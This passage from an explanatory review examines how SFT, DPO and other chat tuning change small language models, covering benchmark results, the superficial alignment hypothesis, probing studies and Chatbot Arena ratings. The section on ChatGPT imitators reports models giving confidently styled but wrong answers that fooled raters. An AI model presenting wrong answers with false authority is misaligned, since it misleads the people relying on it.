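| SFT, then DPO | 66% | −1.15 | 44% | −3.68 |

The combination of SFT and DPO scored best on helpfulness, followed by SFT alone and then DPO alone, the same order that Zephyr's developers found with Mistral 7B. But with 50 requests, each percentage has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. SFT's 34-point gain over the base model is far too large to be chance, but the further 10 points from DPO represent only five more helpful replies and could easily be chance. The average scores also suggest that DPO added little, since SFT raised the average by 1.57 and DPO then raised it by 0.17. SFT's lead over DPO alone looks more convincing in the averages than in the percentages, though DPO had the shorter and more restricted training.

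There is no good evidence that any of the training made the model safer. SFT alone produced more harmless replies than the combination, and the combination had the lowest average score on harmful requests, although Pant describes it in the abstract as the best on every measure. These differences are small. The data may partly explain the lack of improvement, because Pant found many pairs in the harmlessness set whose chosen reply was about as harmful as the rejected one.

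### What the reward model can show

OpenAssistant, an open project, trained the reward model on human comparisons, including HH-RLHF itself, so it can detect whether a reply resembles the ones people preferred in that dataset. A higher score on new requests is reasonable evidence that OPT-350M learned something general about those preferences and didn't just memorise its training replies. A reward model also takes little compute to run and gives the same reply the same score every time.

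The scoring model can't establish that a reply is true, or that people with other kinds of request would find it useful. It was also trained on the same labels as the models it scores, so it may give higher scores to replies that reflect the dataset's quirks, much as a GPT-4 judge may favor habits learned from GPT-4's labels.

The percentages also depend on the cut-offs, which Pant chose after looking at sample replies. Some of the base model's replies were empty or irrelevant and scored very low. Part of SFT's gain may therefore come from learning to reply at all, which is a real but modest improvement. Pant observed that helpful replies often scored above zero, but even the best version averaged −1.15.

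### DPO on questions with fixed answers

GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained it at Stanford to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The model doesn't write an answer to this task. It picks one of two labels, and for DPO the right label was the chosen answer and the wrong label the rejected one. They had 283,011 training examples and measured accuracy on another 40,430:

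| Training of GPT-2 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT checkpoint raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 more correct answers out of 40,430. Feng and Yang ran each method once and picked the best epoch using the same questions, so they don't treat the differences as statistically significant. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA had a larger effect, raising SFT accuracy from 87.70% to 89.87%.

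DPO alone did almost as well as SFT, whereas it failed badly on Mistral 7B. The reason is probably in the formula. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log p_{\text{right}}-\log p_{\text{wrong}})\big).$$

With only two labels, $p_{\text{wrong}}=1-p_{\text{right}}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the expression inside the logarithm then simplifies to $p_{\text{right}}$, and the loss becomes $-\log p_{\text{right}}$, which is exactly the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used a $\beta$ of 0.2, which puts relatively more weight on examples the model already gets right, but the aim is the same. If their code matches the formula, the experiment compares two versions of nearly the same training. The task also has no chat template to learn. (Pant prints a loss without a reference model as well, but used Hugging Face's TRL library, whose standard DPO includes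 one.)

Feng and Yang's second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. They had 131 sonnets for training and between 65 and 325 preference pairs, in which Shakespeare's lines were the chosen answer and the model's own were the rejected one. The score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the continuation shares with the original, so a good poem in different words would score poorly. They describe DPO's gains across the two tasks as small and task-dependent.

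Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, ran a similar experiment on medical exam questions. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch, then used SFT separately on each of three exam sets to teach it to predict the label of the right answer. They then ran DPO, this time with a reference model, on pairs of right and wrong answers. In testing, they counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model again generated no text.

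| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Average | 37.0 | 38.4 |

Guessing would score 25 on the first three tests. All four scores rose, but the published margins run from 0.6 to 1.8 points per score, so no single gain is clearly more than noise. (The text calls the MMLU change a slight fall at one point, but the tables show a rise.)

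DPO had a much larger effect on the probabilities. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew from 0.104 to 0.540, which means a right answer went from being typically 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to 1.7 times as likely. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer is the most likely option, so a wider gap does not always raise it. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and its nearest rival 0.3, raising the 0.4 to 0.6 does not change the score.

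Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make but did not supply missing knowledge. The scores are consistent with this, though they didn't test whether more SFT of the same length would have widened the gap just as much. An earlier stage of their training had a similar result. During 25,000 steps of extra pre-training on text selected for its similarity to the exam questions, the model's perplexity on that kind of text halved, but its average accuracy without SFT stayed at about 30% through the first 20,000 steps. However, the selection kept the top half of a pool of general web text for each exam set, so much of the selected text may not have been medical.

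### Easier data for the smallest SmolLM2 models

SmolLM2's 135- and 360-million-parameter versions are more relevant to conversation, because both were trained with SFT on dialogues and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Their developers left function calling and the hardest MagPie-Ultra conversations out of the SFT data to match it to the models' capacity, according to *SmolLM2*.

Function calling requires a model to choose the right piece of outside software, copy its name exactly and fill in each value in a strict format, and one wrong character can make the call fail. A very small model may learn only what such answers look like, and training on them could make it worse at simpler requests that it could otherwise handle. Removing these hard examples is also consistent with the finding by Harada and colleagues that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained more from data they could already predict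 well. But SmolLM2's developers report no comparison of the two small models with and without the hard examples, so how much the removal helped is unknown.

The model cards, Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M-Instruct* and Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-360M-Instruct*, give scores for the base models and the finished chat models:

| Test | 135M base | 135M chat | 360M base | 360M chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | – | 29.9 | – | 41.0 |
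| GSM8K | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| MMLU | 31.5 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 32.8 |
| ARC (school science) | 43.9 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 43.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 42.1 | 40.9 | 54.5 | 52.1 |

The 360-million-parameter model also scored 3.66 on MT-Bench. The smaller model's card lists an MT-Bench score of 19.8, which is impossible on a 10-point scale. Neither model card includes scores taken after SFT but before DPO, so they can't show what DPO contributed.

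The base models have no IFEval scores, so the best evidence that chat training matters at these sizes comes from a comparison with the previous generation. The original SmolLM with 135 million parameters was nearly as good a base model as its successor, scoring 41.2 on HellaSwag against 42.1, but its chat version scored only 17.2 on IFEval, against 29.9. At 360 million parameters, the chat model's IFEval score rose from 19.8 to 41.0 between generations, while the base model's HellaSwag score rose by less than 3 points.

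The chat data had changed a great deal in between. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM-360M-Instruct*, the first release of the original series used WebInstructSub and programming examples for SFT, followed by DPO on HelpSteer for the 135-million-parameter model. Better dialogues probably account for most of the improvement on IFEval, but some of it may come from training on similar instructions, since the full SmolTalk set includes constraints modelled on that test.

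The drop on ARC is not limited to very small models. SmolLM2's 1.7-billion-parameter version lost 8.8 points, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 8.1 in the same developers' tests. Because models trained so differently lost similar amounts, what looks like a heavy alignment tax may be partly due to how the test presents its questions to chat models.

The choice of test matters as much for these models as for larger ones. The chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B scores lower than SmolLM2-360M on IFEval (31.6 vs. 41.0), but higher on MT-Bench (4.16 vs. 3.66) and GSM8K (26.8 vs. 7.4).

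### Settings that do not carry over between sizes

Ordinary DPO treats every pair alike, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, developed several methods that also use the difference between the two answers' ratings. The loss for the main one, RDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\cdot\text{gap}-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right),$$

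where the gap is the same as in DPO and $g$ is the difference in ratings. The new setting, $\beta_1$, controls how far to trust the ratings, with smaller values meaning more trust. In DPO, a pair has half of its maximum weight when the gap is zero. In RDPO, this happens when the gap reaches $g/\beta_1$. For answers one rating point apart, that is a gap of 10 if $\beta_1$ is 0.1 and a gap of 200 if $\beta_1$ is 0.005, so the smaller value pushes the model much harder.

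Viano and colleagues trained SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. At all three sizes, the model trained with RDPO, a method that uses ratings, had a win rate of more than 90% against the model it started from. Two other methods that use ratings did better than RDPO at the smallest size, and a fourth, ML-RDPO, beat ordinary DPO at every size.

These win rates are less impressive because the models were compared with base models that had no SFT, and Viano and colleagues reported whichever epoch had the highest win rate. A model can beat such a base model nine times out of ten and still be a poor assistant. The results show that training on UltraFeedback can greatly change the output of a 135-million-parameter model in a direction that a judge prefers, but not how much ordinary DPO adds after SFT.

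The more useful result for developers is that a method's best settings for a small model can be very different from those at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Viano and colleagues first tried five values of $\beta_1$ on Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, which has 7 billion parameters. The best was 0.1, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 23.4%. At 0.008, the lowest value they tried, the win rate was 15.2%, almost no gain. (The opponent was probably GPT-4, since a checkpoint compared with itself would score 50%.) But for SmolLM2 1.7B the best value was 0.005, lower than any they had tried on Zephyr. They also had to retune the older methods for the SmolLM2 models.

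They suggest that a model's size affects how much weight to give the ratings. It may, but Zephyr had already been through SFT, while SmolLM2 had not. A base model has to change more before it answers requests well, so it might benefit from giving the ratings more weight, whatever its size. Either way, a developer who copies settings from a 7-billion-parameter recipe may get a poor result and wrongly blame the method.

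None of these studies isolates the effect of size by holding the data and method fixed. The SmolLM2 experiment comes closest, since it uses one family of models and one preference dataset. But the three base models were pre-trained on 2, 4 and 11 trillion tokens, with different mixtures of text, and each was compared with its own starting model, so their win rates don't share a baseline. A clean comparison would use the same pre-training text, dialogues and preference pairs for every size, then score them all against the same model. It would also tune the settings equally carefully for each size, because a single fixed set would favour whichever model it suited.

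## Whether tuning adds ability or changes manner

DPO widened the gap between right and wrong answers in MedLLM but raised its accuracy only slightly. This fits the broader claim that a language model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge to a user. If so, chat training can't make up for a weak base model, which is a problem for small models. The evidence supports the claim fairly well for facts, but much less well for skills such as arithmetic, which keep improving with more examples.

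### A thousand examples and a very large model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this claim the superficial alignment hypothesis, "alignment" meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They reasoned that if this training teaches only style and format, a small set of examples should be enough. They tested this by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without a preference stage. They took 750 examples from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the same helpful tone.

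Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is arguably stronger evidence. In ten live conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 replies, unsurprisingly, since its training examples had only one turn each. After further training that included 30 longer dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so the base model must have had most of that ability already.

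The preference votes are harder to interpret. The hypothesis predicts that tuning on a thousand examples will satisfy raters, but so does the simpler idea that raters mostly notice style. The comparison included no separate test of knowledge or arithmetic.

The result may not carry over to small models. A base model with 1 billion parameters has far less knowledge than one with 65 billion, so it could learn LIMA's assured tone and still give answers with little content. In experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues found that training was more stable with at least 2,000 examples. Increasing the data up to 16-fold did not raise helpfulness scores, while filtering it for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. But the scores came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and style tends to raise judge models' ratings. In experiments by Harada and colleagues on models with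 7 to 9 billion parameters, LIMA's data helped less than Alpaca or UltraChat.

### Prompting a base model to act like an assistant

If tuning mainly changes a model's manner, then showing a base model that manner in the prompt should work nearly as well as tuning. Before testing this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how many of a tuned model's token choices differ from the base model's. They had the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose.

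Averaged over 1,000 requests, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues put the share outside the top three at 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The 92.2% figure implies nearly 8%, so the two calculations must differ a little. Many of the tokens outside the top three were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and the base and tuned models differed most near the start of an answer.

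This understates the change, because at every step the base model is given the text the tuned model has already written. A 200-token answer would still contain ten or more places where the base model would probably have written something else. A single different token can change the whole answer, as when "cannot" turns it into a refusal or a wrong digit makes a sum incorrect.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers, which takes up 1,011 tokens. The examples open by engaging with the request, set out detailed points, often as a numbered list, and finish with a short summary. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5. These are the scores for helpfulness:

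| Model | Base, plain prompt | Base, URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

The prompt also raised the factuality rating of Llama 2 7B from 3.14 to 4.16, close to the tuned version's 4.26. The prompt changed no weights, so much of the base model's apparent ignorance was a failure to answer properly. The prompted model's main weakness was safety, where it scored 4.29 against the tuned version's 5.00. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and tasks that need an interactive agent may still require training.

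Prompting looked less impressive on MT-Bench, with its follow-up questions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared base models using URIAL with their developers' tuned versions:

| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
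| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |

On first turns, the prompt beat tuning for only two of the models compared, the first version of Mistral 7B and the much larger Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned versions were also trained on far more than three examples, so part of the gap reflects better chat training rather than a limit of prompting. When Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same examples, in sets of 3 to 4,000, prompting and tuning did about equally well on first turns if the examples were good. Tuning was still clearly better on second turns. Putting two-turn examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score to 6.44, closing a little under half of the gap to the tuned version.

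Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, and their software also penalised repetition. With those settings, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without examples and 7.00 with them. The base model did much worse with more random sampling, whereas the tuned version scored well under every setting. Tuning therefore makes good answers dependable, even where the base model can already produce them.

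The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. With six examples in the prompt, three of them chosen for their effect on the MT-Bench score, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on first turns. When the researchers shifted the answers by one so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13, even though the answers and their style were unchanged. None of these experiments used a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a 360-million-parameter base model could respond to a prompt in the same way.

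### Imitators that sounded like ChatGPT

A model's good manner can also hide a lack of knowledge. In 2023 many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitators for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, starting from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). Their broad training set combined about 50,000 conversations shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

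In the human test, 71 crowd workers saw pairs of answers to 255 requests without knowing which came from ChatGPT. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked a second time, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitator gives a tidy overview, a bulleted list and a closing summary, but the explanation is completely wrong, which few crowd workers would know.

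Gudibande and colleagues then ran tests with known answers. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Imitation aimed at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, ChatGPT generated about 6,000 short questions and answers similar to those in the test. Broad imitation didn't improve scores on MMLU or the HumanEval coding test. Adding more of the same data didn't help either, but starting from a larger base model did.

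The scores don't quite prove that broad imitation destroyed knowledge. Natural Questions counts exact matches, so a model that has learned to answer in paragraphs may lose marks for a correct reply, as OLMo 7B may have done on arithmetic. The targeted data taught the models to answer in a few words, which could account for some of the gain. The learning rate of $2\times10^{-3}$ is also suspiciously high. It is a hundred times the rate that suited Granite 7B, and updates that large can damage a model. But if the models had learned much of ChatGPT's knowledge from its conversations, their MMLU scores should have shown it, because multiple-choice tests don't grade style.

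Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on building better base models. They also warn, though they did not test this, that training a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess.

### Skills that keep improving

Arithmetic is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because a more pleasant tone doesn't raise scores on GSM8K. The mathematics in OLMoE's SFT data brought a large gain on that test. Constraint training also brought Tülu 3 a large gain on unfamiliar constraints, where tone isn't scored either.

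*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with versions trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On GSM8K, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the version trained on arithmetic solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the arithmetic version 0.24%. On questions that combine several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the version trained on the task, which was also more accurate (36%, against 21% for the LIMA version).

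They also varied the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 where the data allowed, for mathematics, code, multi-step questions and instruction following. Scores roughly followed a power law,

$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply the score by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15. The gains get harder to buy but don't stop after the first thousand examples. The pattern was less regular for instruction following, which they measured with IFEval, than for the other skills.

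Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, much as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full 7,500. A model trained on only 100 examples would therefore look fully trained at a glance, but it would get many more problems wrong than one trained on the full set.

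Even this doesn't settle whether the training created an ability. The researchers also wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions that contained none of this news, it answered 32% correctly. The model must have been making better use of what it already had, whether that was stray later text in its pre-training data or information that helped it guess well.

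### New ability or easier access

A fair test has to give the base model every chance to show what it can do, with good prompts, sensible settings and perhaps a little training, then measure how much had to be added. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this idea into a formula. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the remaining complexity of the task is

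$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

One way to test whether tuning adds ability is to measure the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a target score when it can use the model. $P$ has to contain everything added to the model, such as a prompt, extra weights or compressed training data. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. If a few kilobytes are enough to get good arithmetic, nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already, because a file that small couldn't hold it. If $P$ needs gigabytes, the additions may have supplied much of the skill.

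They applied this to SmolLM3 3B and to OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They also compared untrained, pre-trained and chat-trained versions of the two smaller models. Strong scores first became possible after pre-training, but a pre-trained model typically needed a program of megabytes to gigabytes to reach its best scores. After chat training, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

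Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this as support for a version of the hypothesis in which pre-training provides the ability and chat training makes it easy to use. That seems right for abilities that a program of a few kilobytes can bring out. It is less clear for the highest scores, since the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and even a one-gigabyte program is not a small addition to that. There is also no way to compute the shortest program, so although finding a short one proves that the ability was within easy reach, failing to find one does not prove that it wasn't.

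*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division between later training stages in a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. A minimal amount of SFT was enough to teach the form of a worked solution, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. That would fit the 9 points that RLVR added to the same model family's GSM8K score after DPO. But a reward for correct answers can also make a model more often choose a method it already knew, so a higher score after reinforcement learning could reflect either new ability or more frequent use of existing ability.

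### What a model represents and what it answers

Another approach is to look inside the model for information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (November 2026) did this in *Represented but misread* for six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their chat-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries.

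Laubrock compared two ways of telling AI texts from human ones, using the same texts for both. He trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity and tested it on texts it hadn't seen. He also asked the model whether each text was by an AI or a human, and recorded how much more probable it made the answer "AI" than "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. He scored both methods with $d'$, a measure of how well a method separates two groups. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts do. A $d'$ of 1.35 means that a random AI text outscores a random human one about 83% of the time.

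The typical probe scored 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near zero, and many scored below it. Chat training lowered the models' scores by 0.34 on average (95% range 0.11 to 0.56), with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons. Where developers had released a checkpoint for each stage, most of the change came during SFT. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed there through reinforcement learning and DPO.

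With another task the effect went the other way. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, using public data. The table gives the scores for their answers, with the largest improvement first. The highest possible score was 4.54:

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
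| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

In every base model, the probe could tell true statements from false ones perfectly, but four of the six gave poor answers. Chat training greatly improved those four. By an ability test alone, Apertus would seem to have learned how negation works during SFT, when the necessary information was there beforehand. (The two Gemma base models seldom answered with either of the expected words, so their low scores are less certain.)

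Laubrock also copied internal activity from one checkpoint into another to find where the change was. From about the middle of the network onward, it was mainly at the positions after the text, where the model processes the end of the prompt and prepares its answer. That suggests a change in how the model uses the information. In OLMo 2, though, tuning changed more than manner. SFT also changed how the model represented the negated statement, and copying that part alone transferred up to 82% of the improvement.

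In a further experiment, he trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Its $d'$ on the newspaper passages rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random, though probes could recover the information in the texts about as easily as before. On the chat messages, the same training lowered $d'$ to −0.58. The model evidently applied the signs of AI-written news to casual chat, where they point the wrong way.

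The word "represented" may overstate the probe results. A classifier that only counted words spotted AI texts as well as the probes did, so the information was on the surface of the text, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. The decline also depended on how the question was worded, appearing under all three versions of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The newspaper passages came from just 14 articles. Laubrock could trace the authorship change through the network in only two models, and his small training runs did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official SFT. All the models had at least 4 billion parameters.

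### What this means for getting a useful answer

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a sound guide for facts. A small model that didn't learn a date in pre-training is unlikely to learn it from general chat data, so someone who needs that date will do better with a stronger base model or by putting the source in the prompt. The hypothesis is also right that manner alone matters a good deal, since a base model that learned the capital of France is still unhelpful if it responds to the question with more quiz questions.

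Critics of the view that tuning only changes a model's manner are right about tasks that a model can be trained on directly. Someone who wants correct sums or an answer under 100 words is better off with a model trained for that task, whether the training created the skill or only brought it out.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the information. In Laubrock's study, putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt reliably improved the judgements of chat messages in 8 of 11 cases, so it can be worth adding examples before giving up on a model. Wrong answers that sound right are a greater danger than rambling ones. A base model's rambling at least gives the reader a reason to check, but Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models made their mistakes in clear, confident lists.

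## What human raters and users prefer

Human ratings are a useful check on judge models, although people have biases too. In paid studies, raters clearly preferred tuned models to untuned ones, and visitors to the website Chatbot Arena have cast millions of votes on finished chat models. There is much less human evidence on how preference optimisation changes a small open model after SFT. The clearest result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in 2023.

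### InstructGPT's paid raters

The raters who preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose people who did well in a screening test on sensitive and harmful content. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote example answers, ranked the models' outputs for training, and judged the finished models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training.

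The raters compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT. The small InstructGPT had a higher win rate against this model than GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The gap was wider between models of equal size, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. SFT and preference training each raised the win rate.

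InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group, so the models hadn't simply learned the tastes of the 40 people in the first group. But most comparisons had only one rater, and raters in the final tests were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

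Raters prioritized helpfulness in training, but their instructions may also have taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model answers that the outcome can't be predicted accurately, then lists several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward humility, and the reward model learned the raters' preference for cautious answers.

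This is only indirect evidence about small open models. OpenAI never released InstructGPT's weights, and the model was trained on answers written by people, then with PPO on human rankings. Most small open models are trained on answers written by larger models, then tuned with DPO on preferences labeled by a judge model. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before developers commonly mixed instruction data into pre-training, so it probably had more to gain from tuning than a recent base model.

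### Crowd workers and a 7-billion-parameter model

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. They trained it with SFT on 10,000 Alpaca examples, then had crowd workers choose between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 requests. They trained a reward model on those choices and used PPO to train LLaMA to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

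Crowd workers preferred the SFT model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 44% of the time before PPO and 55% of the time after it. The test had 805 requests, so the 11-point gain is much too large to be due to chance. Preference training can therefore make a small open model's answers more appealing to people as well as to judge models. The result doesn't show how much DPO would add to a current SFT model, because the SFT model in this test was trained on only 10,000 rather flawed examples.

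### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types any request and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and they averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compare just one reply from each model.

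The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of DPO. It treats the chance that one language model beats another as depending only on the difference between their ratings, and the site finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models can be compared even if they were never paired, because their results against shared opponents link them. The site rescales the ratings to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%. Each rating has a margin of error, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own.

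A rating only shows how a model compares with others, so people may be dissatisfied even with a highly rated one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters' standards have risen over time. The voters also differ from typical users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers, and cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Someone who wants a small model to tidy up emails may have different preferences.

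### Adjusting the votes for style

Voters tend to reward length and formatting, as judge models do. In August 2024 the site's organisers introduced style control, which adds the differences in style between the two answers to the rating formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, use four such differences, in the number of tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists:

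$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big).$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two models' ratings, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in DPO. Each $z$ measures one difference in style, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The software divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra tokens matter much more in a short reply. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. With the style terms in the formula, the ratings $\xi$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike.

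Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can overcorrect. Explaining the steps of a solution makes an answer both longer and better, so the formula may attribute some of the explanation's effect to length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

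### Where small open models have ranked

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared the style-controlled ranking of April 18, 2025 with automatic scores for 23 chat models. Only three of the 23 had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows them with some of their neighbours:

| Model | Rank by human votes | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | IFEval |
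|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 44.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 20.0 | 77.1 |
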